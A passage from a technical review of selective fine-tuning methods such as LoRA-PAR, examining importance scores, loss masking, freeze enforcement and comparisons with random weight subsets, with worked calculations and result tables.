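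If a question has 20 tokens and its answer has 2, the loss without the mask averages over 22 predictions, and the answer gets 2/22, or 9 per cent, of the weight. Two adapter elements might both have the value w = 0.1. The first affects only the answer, with an average gradient of 0.5 per answer token. The second affects mainly the question, with an average gradient of 0.1 per question token and 0.05 per answer token. For this one example, the Fisher term F is the square of the gradient g, and the score is |gw − ½Fw²|.

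| Element | Loss mask | g | F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0488 |
| First | No | 0.045 | 0.0021 | 0.0045 |
| Second | Yes | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| Second | No | 0.095 | 0.0091 | 0.0095 |

The first element scores ten times as high as the second with the mask, but only half as high without it. Dropping the mask divides the first element's gradient by 11 and its Fisher term by 121.

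The mask removes the prompt's predictions from the loss, but the prompt still affects the gradient. When the model predicts an answer token, it attends to values it computed at the prompt positions. An adapter element that helped compute those values therefore affects the answer loss and gets part of its gradient from the prompt positions. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) makes the same point about its own architecture, where masked tokens still update the model's internal state and gradients from the answer flow back through those updates. The last layer is a partial exception because its feed-forward output at a prompt position affects only the prediction made there. Under the mask, its feed-forward elements therefore get gradients only from positions that predict answer tokens.

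The wording of a masked prompt can therefore change the scores. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) describes how to measure such effects by replacing one prompt token, keeping the length the same, and computing how much the gradient from an answer token changes along a chosen direction. The paper's aim is to choose which tokens to train on, but the same measurement could show how much an element's score depends on the phrasing of 100 questions.

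### Training with and without loss on the prompt

Several studies have tested whether masking the prompt produces a better model. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) computed the loss on the instruction as well as the answer, leaving out only the fixed formatting tokens. They trained LLaMA-2 7B on seven datasets. Compared with masking the prompt, this raised the average score over 18 standard tasks by 0.5 to 2.5 points for every dataset. Results varied more on AlpacaEval 1.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older model. The win rate rose from 4.4 to 9.8 per cent with one training dataset and fell slightly with another. The benefit was largest when prompts were long and answers short, or when there were few training examples. Shi and colleagues attribute it to reduced overfitting, since the loss was higher on the training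 data but lower on new data.

Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, gave prompt tokens a fraction of the weight of answer tokens in the loss. They tried ten fractions from 0 to 1 on two models and three datasets. The fraction had a statistically significant effect only on the dataset with short answers, which were about 8 per cent as long as the prompts. The best overall fraction on that dataset was about 0.24. Small fractions above zero also left the model's weights closer to their pretrained values than full masking (a fraction of 0) did, while fractions above 0.1 moved them much farther. Including prompt tokens in the loss can therefore change how far the weights move, but the total distance does not show which weights moved.

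The largest of these comparisons, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, covers 525 models, one for each of 35 combinations of prompt and answer weights in each of 15 pairings of a model with a dataset. The conventional mask never had the best average score, and equal weights for all tokens had the best score in only one pairing. The best combination beat the conventional mask by 6.55 per cent on average. However, that combination was chosen from the 35 by its scores on the same benchmarks that measured the gain, so some of the gain is probably luck.

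None of these studies scores individual weights, and Huang and colleagues do not compare their scores with unmasked ones. In *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning*, Suresh, Nkisi-Orji and Wiratunga (2026) also use only the output tokens to score a text-generating model. Their score measures how strongly the model's raw outputs respond to each weight. After they fine-tuned a small Llama model on maths, the scores correlated with how far the weights had moved (median 0.63 across layers). But they computed the scores after training, so the correlation does not show that scores can predict which weights will move. They also did not try adding the prompt tokens.

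The effect of the loss mask on the scores themselves therefore seems to be untested. Scoring the same 200 questions with and without the mask, and counting how many of the selected elements change, would test it with little compute. The worked example suggests that the choice matters most for short answers, which are more likely for quick questions than for multi-step ones.

### Scoring elements that have learned nothing

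Huang and colleagues fill B and A with small random numbers before scoring, so the removal score estimates the effect of deleting one of those numbers from an untrained adapter.

The chain rule shows what such a score contains. Let G be the gradient of the loss for the frozen matrix W, and let s be the constant α/r that scales the adapter, which is 8 here. The gradient for the element of B in row i and column k is

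s × (G_i1 A_k1 + G_i2 A_k2 + …)

Because the elements of A are random, with a typical size σ, this sum is also random. Its typical size is σ times the length of row i of G, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score multiplies the gradient by the element's own value, which is random too. Leaving out the curvature term, which is normally tiny for elements this small,

score ≈ s × σ² × (length of row i of G) × |z₁z₂|

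where z₁ and z₂ behave like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. An element of A has the same kind of score, with a column of G in place of the row.

The row length reflects how strongly the new data push on that row of W, and it would stay nearly the same with a different random seed. The seed determines the other two factors. z₁ has some practical meaning, because an element with a large z₁ has a large gradient and will train quickly from this particular start. z₂ is the element's own starting value, which doesn't affect how useful it would be to train. The choice among the eight elements in each row of B is therefore close to random. Chance alone makes the score at the 90th percentile about 45 times the score at the 10th.

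The adapter's random initial values also change the model before any training. Huang and colleagues give their distribution as N(0, 0.01). If 0.01 is the standard deviation, the adapter adds a random number of typical size 0.002 to each entry of W, compared with around 0.02 for the entries themselves. If 0.01 is the variance, the added numbers are a hundred times larger and would far exceed the pretrained weights, so 0.01 is more likely to be the standard deviation.

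This noise does not necessarily do lasting harm. In *Beyond Zero Initialization*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that starting both B and A with random nonzero values generally did not reduce accuracy and made training less sensitive to a learning rate that was too low, provided the values were of a suitable size. They suggest that fine-tuning corrects the noise. But they train every element of B and A, while LoRA-PAR freezes most of them. If training starts from the values used for scoring, the frozen elements keep their random values and continue to add noise to the model.

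Some of Huang and colleagues' results fit this concern. The untrained model solves 13.3 per cent of GSM8K problems. When they trained only the top 0.3 per cent of the adapter elements, accuracy fell to 8.87 per cent, and with adapters on the attention matrices alone it fell to zero. The frozen noise might explain these drops, although training so few elements could also have spoiled the format of the answers.

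The scores are easier to interpret in another version of the experiment, which uses PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that initialises B and A from the main components of the pretrained matrix. Each element then holds part of what the model learned in pretraining, so its removal score estimates the effect of removing something the model already uses.

### From a ranking to an update mask

Huang and colleagues sort the elements by score and keep the highest until their scores add up to a share θ of the total. With adapters on all six matrices and θ set to 0.9, this keeps about 40 per cent of the elements, or about 7 million. Training these elements outperformed training an equal number chosen at random. An element can be selected for both kinds of question, and two further settings control how many of these shared elements each stage trains.

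Eight per cent of the elements hold half of the total importance, but the random starting values would concentrate the scores even if every row and column of G had the same length. The last column of this table follows from the distribution of |z₁z₂| alone. The ranking therefore doesn't by itself show that the task relies on a small part of the adapter.

| θ | Elements kept by Huang and colleagues | Elements kept if only chance separated the scores |
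|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 40.6% | 52% |

The real scores are more concentrated than chance would make them, so some of the concentration comes from the data and the model. The difference is modest at θ = 0.9, and part of it probably comes from layers with larger gradients overall, which a single ranking favours.

### Two stages of training, both guided by supervised scores

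The first stage is one pass of ordinary supervised training on the System 1 questions. The second stage uses a different update mask and trains on the System 2 questions with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. For each question, the model samples eight answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A correct answer earns 2 points. Four smaller rewards, worth up to half a point each, depend on the layout of the response and whether the answer is a whole number, so half of the maximum reward doesn't depend on the answer being correct.

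Format can matter a great deal on this benchmark. Before any fine-tuning, a second model, Qwen-2.5 7B, solved 21.91 per cent of the problems with no example in its prompt and 62.02 per cent with one. Training the selected elements may therefore partly teach a model how to present an answer. The order of the training stages also matters. Qwen reached 68.69 per cent after supervised training and 81.65 per cent after reinforcement learning was added. In the reverse order, it reached 70.81 per cent after reinforcement learning and fell to 68.46 per cent after supervised training.

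The second-stage mask, like the first, comes from scores based on the supervised loss on reference answers. The training signals can differ greatly, because the supervised gradient increases the probability of one written solution, while the reinforcement-learning gradient depends on differences in reward between the model's own attempts. If all eight attempts at a question earn the same reward, the question contributes no reward signal, however large its supervised gradient is. An element could therefore rank high for the reference solutions but matter little in the second stage, or the reverse.

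Timing adds to the mismatch, because the published algorithm takes both sets of scores as inputs, so the second set is computed before the first stage of training. Lin, Xue and colleagues measured how quickly such a selection can go out of date. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B on a series of tasks and repeatedly identified the 1 per cent of weights with the highest scores. They compared the first and later selections by Jaccard overlap, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 78.3 per cent a quarter of the way through training and 44.7 per cent at the end. For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 44.7 per cent means that 38 per cent of the original weights had dropped out, which is a considerable change but less than the paper's conclusion that more than half had been replaced. Their scores are for a model's own weights and not for adapter elements,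 so the rate may differ in LoRA-PAR.

Computing the second mask after the first stage, using gradients from the reinforcement-learning objective, could plausibly fix both problems. Huang and colleagues do not report trying this.

### Enforcing the freeze

The standard way to freeze weights is to withhold a whole matrix from the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into updates. This works for W, but not for 60 per cent of the elements scattered through B and A. Huang and colleagues instead use gradient hooks, small functions that multiply each gradient by the update mask before it reaches the optimiser.

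A zero gradient does not always mean a zero update. Many optimisers also apply weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. In AdamW, the usual choice for language models, each step is

new weight = old weight − η × (gradient step) − η × λ × old weight

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. A hook that zeroes the gradient from the start of training removes the middle term and leaves the last one. Huang and colleagues use a λ of 0.1 in the reinforcement-learning stage, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Each step would then shrink a frozen element by at most one part in two million, and even 10,000 steps would shrink it by only half a per cent.

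The older optimiser, Adam, could move frozen weights further. It adds λ times the weight to the gradient after the hook has run, then divides the result by its own recent size, so even a tiny leftover gradient produces a step of nearly the full learning rate. After 1,000 steps, a frozen element could have moved 0.005 towards zero, which would halve an element that started at 0.01. Huang and colleagues call their optimiser only "Adam", a name people often use for either version.

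Lin, Xue and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the mask after AdamW has computed its complete update, so a frozen weight gets neither a gradient step nor weight decay. The mask also stops momentum, the running average of past gradients, from moving a frozen weight after its gradient has gone to zero. Momentum matters in their method because they choose a new set of frozen weights every 500 steps, so a weight may be frozen just after it has been trained.

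Standard optimisers store their running values for a whole matrix even if most of its gradients are zero. Huang and colleagues state that the optimiser's memory use scales with the number of active elements, but this would need a special implementation. They also verify the mask by counting the trainable elements, which confirms how many elements the mask selects. Comparing the frozen elements before and after training would directly test whether they stayed unchanged, which the count does not show.

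### Adapter elements are not the model's weights

Even a perfect freeze within B and A does not confine the changes to a sub-network of the model. Each entry of the product BA is a sum over the rank:

(BA)_ij = B_i1 A_1j + B_i2 A_2j + … + B_i8 A_8j

In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, changing one element of B alters a whole row of 4,096 entries, and changing one element of A alters a whole column. An entry is guaranteed to stay the same only if all 16 elements in its sum are frozen. If 40 per cent of the elements are trainable and evenly scattered, the chance that all 16 are frozen is 0.6¹⁶, or about 0.03 per cent, so training changes practically every entry of W. Even with 8 per cent trainable, it would change about 73 per cent of them. These percentages would be lower if the selected elements clustered in a few rows and columns.

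Setting the unselected elements to zero would confine the changes more, because a term in the sum would then be nonzero only if both of its elements were selected. According to *RoseLoRA* (2024), if fractions a and b of the elements in one row of A and one column of B are zero, then a fraction a + b − ab of the entries in their product is zero. With 60 per cent zeros in each, that is 84 per cent. But a rank-8 adapter adds eight such products, and if their zeros fall in different places, only about 25 per cent of the entries in the sum are zero. With 90 per cent zeros in each, at least 92 per cent of the entries in the sum are zero, wherever the zeros fall.

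Other methods put the mask elsewhere. *The Quest for Winning Tickets in Low-Rank Adapters* (Damirchi, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) keeps some whole rows of B and some whole columns of A, and sets the rest to zero. *Train Large, Deploy Compact* (2025) removes a column of B together with the matching row of A, which lowers the rank. *PERP* (2023), a study of retraining pruned models, considers masking the product BA so that adding it to W does not fill in the weights that pruning had set to zero. Applying that mask only after training made the model noticeably worse. Masking during training avoids a sudden change at the end, but requires computing the full product at each step.

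| Where the mask applies | Entries of W that can change |
|---|---|
| Single elements of B and A, with the rest frozen at random values (LoRA-PAR) | Nearly all, at the usual setting |
| Whole rows of B and columns of A | Only those where a selected row crosses a selected column |
| A column of B with the matching row of A | All, but with a change of lower rank |
| The product BA | Exactly the selected entries |

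Masking the rows and columns or the product gives containment in the model's own weights. LoRA-PAR gives containment only among the adapter elements, and even that depends on how the adapter is factored into B and A. For any invertible 8 by 8 matrix M, replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A leaves the product BA unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before. But each new element is a mixture of old ones, so a change to 40 per cent of the old elements could change all of the new ones. Returning the selected elements to their starting values would undo the training, but it would restore the model with the random noise added, not the original LLaMA-2.

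## Does scoring beat choosing weights at random?

A selective method can work well even if its importance score doesn't help. Pretrained models have far more weights than most fine-tuning tasks need, so training almost any subset might be enough. A comparison with LoRA or full fine-tuning can't rule this out, because those methods also train a different number of weights or change them in a different way. The right comparison is with a random-subset baseline, which trains the same number of weights but chooses them at random. The score improves fine-tuning only if the selective method beats this baseline.

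Scored and random masks go back to at least 2021, when Xu and colleagues tried both in Child-Tuning. FISH Mask, which Sung and colleagues published the same year, also trains the weights with the highest Fisher values.

### What makes the comparison fair

Training equal numbers of weights is not enough, because a scored subset may also be spread differently over the network. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Parameter Selection for Efficient Fine-Tuning*, measured how much this matters in an image classifier. Their method, GPS, gives every neuron the same number of trainable incoming weights and picks those with the largest gradients. They compared it with random choices, and with choices made across the whole network at once, always training the same number of weights. These are the mean accuracies on five datasets of birds, flowers, dogs and cars, each averaged over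 three random seeds:

| How the weights are spread | Largest gradients (%) | Random (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen across the whole network | 90.80 | 90.53 |
| Same number for every neuron | 91.36 | 90.83 |

Spreading the chosen weights evenly over the neurons helped about as much as scoring them. Choosing weights at random within every neuron did as well as choosing those with the largest gradients in the whole network, most of which were in the top layers. GPS also spreads its choices over every neuron, so the gain from scoring is best measured against the evenly spread random choice, which GPS beat by 0.53 points. It beat the unspread random choice by 0.83. The 0.53-point gain is small but probably real, since GPS was ahead on all five datasets and the standard deviation of its results between seeds was at most 0.11 points.

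The learning rate can distort the comparison much more. Suppose fine-tuning has to raise one output by 1, and moving a weight changes the output by the weight's slope x times the distance moved. With a squared-error loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by

1 − learning rate × (sum of x² over the trainable weights)

Let the scored subset have 100 weights with a slope of 0.3, and the random subset 100 weights with a slope of 0.1. The sums are 9 and 1, which gives these errors after 20 steps:

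| Learning rate | Scored subset | Random subset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | Almost 0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | Grows without limit | 0 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the score looks very valuable. At a rate of 1, the random subset solves the task and the scored one fails. At their own best rates (0.11 for the scored subset and 1 for the random one), both remove all the error in one step. Scores that favour large gradients pick weights that learn quickly at a given rate, so a test at one fixed rate partly measures speed. The Adam optimiser reduces this effect because it moves every weight by a similar distance whatever the size of its gradient, but the scored subset would still learn about three times as fast at first, instead of nine. A fair test therefore tunes the learning rate separately for each arm.

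Chance also affects the results through the random draw, the order of the training data and the choice of test questions. Two random draws of a million weights will usually be similar, but two draws of eight layers may not be, so tests that select whole layers need several draws.

### LoRA-PAR on school maths

Huang and colleagues ran nine comparisons with random selection on GSM8K, using LLaMA-2 7B and supervised training only. They attached the adapters to the attention matrices (query, key and value), to the three feed-forward matrices, or to all six.

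| Adapted matrices | Elements trained | Scored (%) | Random (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.2% | 15.77 | 0 | 15.77 |
| Attention | 9.9% | 22.29 | 11.22 | 11.07 |
| Attention | 35.7% | 23.35 | 21.30 | 2.05 |
| Feed-forward | 2.9% | 5.76 | 3.11 | 2.65 |
| Feed-forward | 13.1% | 17.36 | 17.13 | 0.23 |
| Feed-forward | 42.9% | 25.47 | 23.43 | 2.04 |
| All six | 2.7% | 11.90 | 6.29 | 5.61 |
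| All six | 12.1% | 15.16 | 13.87 | 1.29 |
| All six | 40.6% | 27.3 | 23.43 | 3.87 |

For two accuracies of about 25 per cent on the 1,319 test questions, the standard error of the gap is

√(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 1,319) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 points, so a gap of less than about 3.3 points could easily be chance. The standard error is smaller when the accuracies are lower. Five of the nine gaps exceed twice their own standard error: all three at the smallest fractions, the one for 9.9 per cent of the attention elements and the one for 40.6 per cent of all elements.

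The scored subset also did better in all nine comparisons, which would have a 1 in 512 chance of happening if each were a fair coin toss. The comparisons are not independent, because they share a model and a test set, but sampling error alone is an unlikely explanation.

That calculation leaves out variation between training runs. Huang and colleagues report no repeats, but another of their experiments seems to include accidental ones. For each of three settings, they list the accuracy after the supervised stage three times, varying only an option that applies to the later stage. Within each setting, the three figures differ by 0.8 to 1.3 points. This makes gaps of about 2 points doubtful, but not gaps of 5 or 11.

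Two of the large gaps occur where training made the model worse. At the smallest fractions, both the scored and the random subsets fell below the untrained model's 13.3 per cent for the feed-forward matrices and for all six together, though the scored subset did less damage. The frozen starting noise may explain part of the difference, because the score favours elements with large starting values and a random choice leaves more of those frozen.

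With about a tenth of the elements trained, scoring beat random choice by 11 points in the attention matrices but by almost nothing in the feed-forward matrices. One possible reason is that scoring mainly chooses between matrices, rather than between elements within them. In layer 5 of the same model, Wang and colleagues found that the gradients of the value matrix summed to five or six times those of the query and key matrices, while the three feed-forward matrices differed by a factor of only 1.4. Scoring the attention elements may therefore largely amount to training the value matrices, whereas random choice puts two thirds of its elements in the query and key matrices. A random choice with the same number of elements in each matrix as the scored one would test this. If it did as well as scoring, the scores would contain useful information about matrices but little about individual elements.

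The comparison is also weak because Huang and colleagues give a single supervised learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴, and mention no separate tuning for the random arm. The gaps between scored and random selection are largest at the smallest fractions of weights. A poor learning rate would hurt most there, but an informative score would also help most there, so the pattern fits either explanation.

Training every element in one supervised stage gave an accuracy of 30.63 per cent, compared with 27.3 for the best scored subset. That gap of 3.3 points is nearly twice its standard error. Training 26 per cent of the elements gave only 24.03. On this evidence, choosing elements by score works better than choosing them at random, but training a subset is still less accurate than training every element.

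### How much reinforcement learning contributed

LoRA-PAR's best result on this benchmark, 41.85 per cent, does not clearly contradict that conclusion, because it comes from the PiSSA version of the method and from two stages of training instead of one. In the second stage, the ordinary PiSSA baseline gets another supervised pass, while LoRA-PAR gets reinforcement learning. A third condition, which trains every PiSSA element but also uses reinforcement learning, helps separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of choosing which elements to train.

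| Elements trained | Second stage | After first stage (%) | After second stage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Supervised | 30.78 | 33.59 |
| All | Reinforcement learning | 30.63 | 37.45 |
| Selected, θ = 0.9 | Reinforcement learning | 28.73 | 38.97 |
| Selected, θ = 0.95 | Reinforcement learning | 30.86 | 41.85 |

The best result beats the ordinary baseline by 8.3 points, of which 3.9 come from replacing the second supervised pass with reinforcement learning. The other 4.4 are the joint effect of selecting elements and sending different questions to each stage, which the experiment does not separate. At θ = 0.9 this joint effect is 1.5 points, less than the standard error of 1.9. After the first stage, selection shows no advantage.

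The joint effect is much larger on Qwen-2.5 7B, where LoRA with reinforcement learning reached only 69.83 per cent and LoRA-PAR reached 81.65, a gap far beyond sampling error. But neither model's results include a second stage that trained randomly chosen weights. Training a random subset with the same division of the questions would show whether the scores contributed to the gain.

### Random masks with a higher learning rate

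The best-known challenge to scoring is Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*. Earlier researchers had usually included random masks as a weak baseline. Xu and Zhang suspected the learning rate, and searched for the best rate separately for each method. They fine-tuned three sizes of OPT, a family of language models from 2022, on 11 language tasks with 1,000 training examples each. Their masks left a random selection of weights trainable in the query and value matrices, fixed from the start. These are the average scores:

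| Method | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 62.36 | 70.16 | 75.82 |
| LoRA | 62.04 | 70.81 | 75.86 |
| Random, 0.1% of weights | 62.06 | 70.88 | 75.83 |
| Random, 0.01% | 60.59 | 70.34 | 76.06 |
| Random, 0.001% | 57.03 | 66.68 | 75.15 |

Training a randomly chosen 0.1 per cent of the weights matched LoRA at every model size. In the largest model, which has 13 billion weights, training 0.001 per cent of them (about 130,000) was nearly enough to match LoRA. LoRA trained between 0.05 and 0.24 per cent, depending on the model.

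Sparser masks needed higher learning rates. The sparsest did best at rates as high as 0.1, at which the other methods quickly diverged. At the low rates that suit full fine-tuning, sparse masks did badly because they were undertrained. On a sentiment task, their accuracy at these rates kept rising with longer training.

Xu and Zhang explain this by the curvature of the loss. Gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the loss's largest curvature. Freezing weights removes their rows and columns from the Hessian, which can lower that eigenvalue but never raise it. When it falls, the loss is flatter along the remaining directions, so larger learning rates are stable. Xu and Zhang measured this fall directly, and proved that in a linear model with many more weights than examples, the eigenvalues shrink roughly in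 proportion to the fraction of weights trained.

Larger steps are also necessary, because the solution is farther away. In the earlier example, 100 weights with a slope of 0.1 can produce the required change if each moves by 0.1, a straight-line distance of 1. A single such weight would have to move by 10. Xu and Zhang found that the trained weights in OPT also ended up farther from their starting point as the mask became sparser, even though fewer of them had moved.

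This casts doubt on any comparison at a single learning rate, especially a rate chosen for LoRA or full fine-tuning. It does not show that scores are useless, since Xu and Zhang did not train a scored subset. Their tasks also leave little room for a scored subset to do better, because random masks already match full fine-tuning.

Most of the tasks are also easy by current standards, such as judging whether a film review is positive or answering a yes-or-no question about a passage. With more data, training very few weights lowered the score. On a reading task with about 27,000 training examples, OPT-1.3B scored 81.2 with full fine-tuning, 80.1 when training 0.1 per cent of the weights, 74.5 with 0.01 per cent and 72.2 with 0.001 per cent. Xu and Zhang warn that random masks may do poorly on complex tasks that demand more of the trainable weights.

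They also repeated the experiment on LLaMA-2 7B with four short tasks, and the random masks stayed within about 3 points of LoRA. On one of the tasks, the best learning rate rose 500-fold as the share of trainable weights fell from 1 to 0.001 per cent. Here too, masks that left whole columns of a matrix trainable did worse than scattered ones, and their accuracy fell faster as they became smaller.

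The GSM8K results above come from a harder task, but the random selection was among adapter elements and the learning rate wasn't tuned. In later experiments, weights were chosen at random with a different optimiser, or whole layers were chosen at random in newer models. These experiments include the results most favourable to scoring.

### Training without gradients

Scoring has a clear advantage in zeroth-order fine-tuning, the training without backpropagation that *MaZO* also uses. Each step shifts all the trainable weights by a small random amount εz, measures the loss on either side, and uses

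estimated gradient = z × (L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)) / 2ε

Each step therefore gives one number about the loss, no matter how many weights are being trained, so freezing some weights can help if the ones still being trained affect the loss.

Guo, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs with Transferable Static Sparsity*, selected the weights with the highest empirical Fisher values. In LLaMA-2 7B, between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the weights in a typical matrix accounted for about half of the total squared gradient. In their analysis, the number of steps needed grows with k/c, where k is the number of weights trained and c is their share of the squared gradient. If the top 1 per cent of weights account for half of the squared gradient, k/c is 50 times smaller than for training everything. A random 1 per cent accounts for about 1 per cent of the squared gradient, so k/c is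 about the same as for training everything.

They then compared several kinds of fixed mask on three language tasks. When 10 per cent of the weights were trained, every kind of mask, including the random one, beat training all the weights. Below 1 per cent, only training the Fisher-selected weights maintained accuracy, which hardly changed between 10 and 0.1 per cent.

Tuning the learning rate could still narrow this gap. The analysis assumes one curvature value for the whole model, but Xu and Zhang's results suggest that a sparse random mask has much lower curvature and can be trained with larger steps. In the one-output example, tuning the rate removes the scored subset's entire advantage, even with this estimator. When Guo and colleagues compared their method's speed with that of training all the weights, they searched rates spanning a factor of ten. If they used a similar range to compare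 masks, the best rate for a sparse random mask may have been outside it.

The advantage was also measured with zeroth-order training, which is weaker than ordinary fine-tuning. LLaMA-2 7B averaged 75.3 per cent over eight tasks and three runs when this method trained only the selected 0.1 per cent of its weights and the rest were compressed to 4 bits. It averaged 73.1 per cent when the method trained every weight, and 82.3 per cent with ordinary full fine-tuning using Adam. Scoring can help more when each training step gives little information, so the advantage may not carry over to training with exact gradients.

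### Choosing layers

The most recent comparison, from October 2026, uses newer models and selects whole layers. Pang and colleagues attached LoRA adapters only to the layers whose output differed most in direction from their input. This measure takes less compute than a layer's average Fisher value, and the two correlate strongly (−0.76 to −0.91 across four models and two tasks). For comparison, they also adapted the same number of layers chosen at random. After training the models on maths problems, they tested them on three maths benchmarks, and on three common-sense benchmarks to see what they had forgotten.

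| Model | Maths: all layers | Random layers | Scored layers | Common sense: before training | All layers | Random layers | Scored layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.8 | 51.4 | 52.2 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8 | 65.3 | 66.9 | 59.1 | 43.8 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.0 | 64.3 | 64.8 | 32.0 | 25.4 | 29.1 | 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.4 | 55.7 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 46.2 |

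For learning maths, the choice of layers made little difference. The scored layers beat the random ones by 0.5 to 1.6 points, but the standard error of such a gap is around 1.7 points, mainly because one benchmark has only 254 questions. Fine-tuning random layers worked about as well as fine-tuning all of them.

Choosing layers by score seems to matter more for forgetting. Three of the models kept 4.7, 5.7 and 7.7 points more common-sense accuracy with scored layers than with random ones, with a standard error of about 1.3. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, nearly all the benefit came from adapting fewer layers, since random layers gave 12.9 of the 14.3 points by which scored layers beat full LoRA.

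Both findings should be checked with more random draws. Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers, and when Pang and colleagues trained them one at a time, the damage to other abilities varied widely from layer to layer. One unlucky draw could therefore lower the random arm's result by several points, and they report only a single figure for each model.

The measure of forgetting is also questionable. Training Llama-3-8B on computer code with ordinary LoRA raised its common-sense score from 32.0 to 61.7. Code is unlikely to have taught it that much common sense, so part of the score probably reflects whether the model gives its answer in the expected form. Some layers may therefore seem to preserve knowledge best partly because training them disturbs the answer format least.

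### Strong results without a random arm

Wang and colleagues report some of the best results for a removal-based score. On LLaMA-2 7B, LoSiA averaged 40.95 over six measures of maths, coding and general knowledge, compared with 38.83 for LoRA and 41.88 for full fine-tuning. But LoSiA also trains part of the output layer, which their LoRA baseline leaves frozen. The methods also use different learning rates, and each figure comes from a single run.

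They did not train a random sub-network, but they did calculate how much of the gradient one would contain. In the value matrix of layer 5, the selected sub-network held 22 per cent of the total absolute gradient and a random one held 6 per cent. A higher learning rate might make up for this nearly fourfold difference.

When Wang and colleagues replaced their score with the size of the gradient alone, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 44.66 to 43.00, which is within sampling error, and the result on general knowledge barely changed. Keeping the first selection of weights throughout training lowered the average of the two benchmarks by 1.5 points, and they conclude that the important weights shift during training. But selecting again also trains more weights over the whole run, and a random sub-network redrawn at the same intervals would have that advantage too.

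*GD-FPS* (Yang, Wei and Lin, 2025) scores each weight by multiplying its size by how much more active its input is on the new task than on the pretraining data, which requires no gradients. With the same number of trainable weights and the same training settings as GPS, this method reached 92.07 per cent on the five datasets of birds, flowers, dogs and cars, where the published figure for GPS is 91.78. On a set of 19 other image tasks, it scored 75.04 and GPS scored 75.18. The paper doesn't include a comparison with randomly chosen weights, so these similar results can't show whether the two scores are equally informative or whether the choice hardly matters once every neuron has some trainable weights.

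### Useful weights and the location of a behaviour

If a scored subset beats a fair random one, the selected weights are better to train at that budget and with that optimiser. They may have larger gradients, lie in a more suitable matrix or do less damage when they change. These explanations don't require the new behaviour to be located in the selected weights, and several of the results above are hard to reconcile with a unique location.

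Guo and colleagues scored the weights of LLaMA-2 7B on general web text, then fine-tuned the same selected weights on each task. When they trained 0.1 per cent of the weights, this worked nearly as well as scoring the weights on the task itself. Most of the score's benefit was therefore not specific to the task. The model's predictions are sensitive in general to the selected weights, which could make them useful for learning many behaviours.

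Good accuracy also doesn't depend on finding one particular set of weights. Yang and colleagues reran the selection step of GPS with different random seeds, batch sizes and amounts of data, and the share of consistently selected weights fell by 20 to 30 per cent. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy of GPS hardly changed between seeds. If fine-tuning somewhat different sets of weights works equally well for the same task, the accuracy from one set can't establish that the task belongs in those weights.

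Random masks that perform as well as full fine-tuning are stronger evidence that a skill has no natural location. In Xu and Zhang's experiments, every weight that changed lay inside a randomly chosen set, and a different draw would have put the same skill elsewhere. This is useful to developers who want to decide in advance where training stores knowledge. It also means that a behaviour may have no preferred location before training, even though the finished model may depend on the particular weights that changed.

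The reverse inference also fails. A random subset may do badly because it contains too few weights, or because its weights have too little influence on the output at the chosen learning rate. The scored subset may only trigger abilities stored in frozen weights, as in the earlier example of answering in French.

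## How far the selected weights overlap between tasks

If each task used its own part of a network, scoring the weights on maths problems and on computer code should select different weights. Several groups have measured the overlap between such selections, and some treat low overlap as evidence that the tasks use different sub-networks. These measurements need a baseline, because two selections can overlap for reasons unrelated to the tasks.

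### Measuring overlap

If the selections for two tasks contain 100 weights each and share 50, they cover 150 different weights in total. Their Jaccard overlap is therefore 50/150, or 0.33, although half of each selection is shared. When two selections are the same size and have Jaccard overlap J, the shared fraction of each is 2J/(1 + J).

Suppose each task selected a random fraction p of the weights, independently of the other. A fraction p² of the weights would fall in both selections and 2p − p² in at least one, so the expected overlap is

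p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

LoRA-PAR selects about 40 per cent of its adapter elements at the usual setting (p = 0.4). Two random selections of that size would have an overlap of about 0.25, while two random selections of 1 per cent (p = 0.01) would have an overlap of about 0.005. An overlap of 0.25 between tasks would therefore be no more than chance at p = 0.4, but about 50 times chance at p = 0.01.

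Scoring the same task twice does not give identical selections, as Yang and colleagues' reruns of GPS showed, and this also limits how much overlap can be expected between two tasks. Other scores are steadier. In *LoKI*, Wang, Ping and colleagues scored rows of weights on a broad test of general knowledge, and the selections from a sample of the test and from the whole test agreed on 97.57 per cent of rows. The overlap between two tasks should be compared with the overlap between repeat scorings of one task, as well as with chance.

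### Why unrelated tasks select some of the same weights

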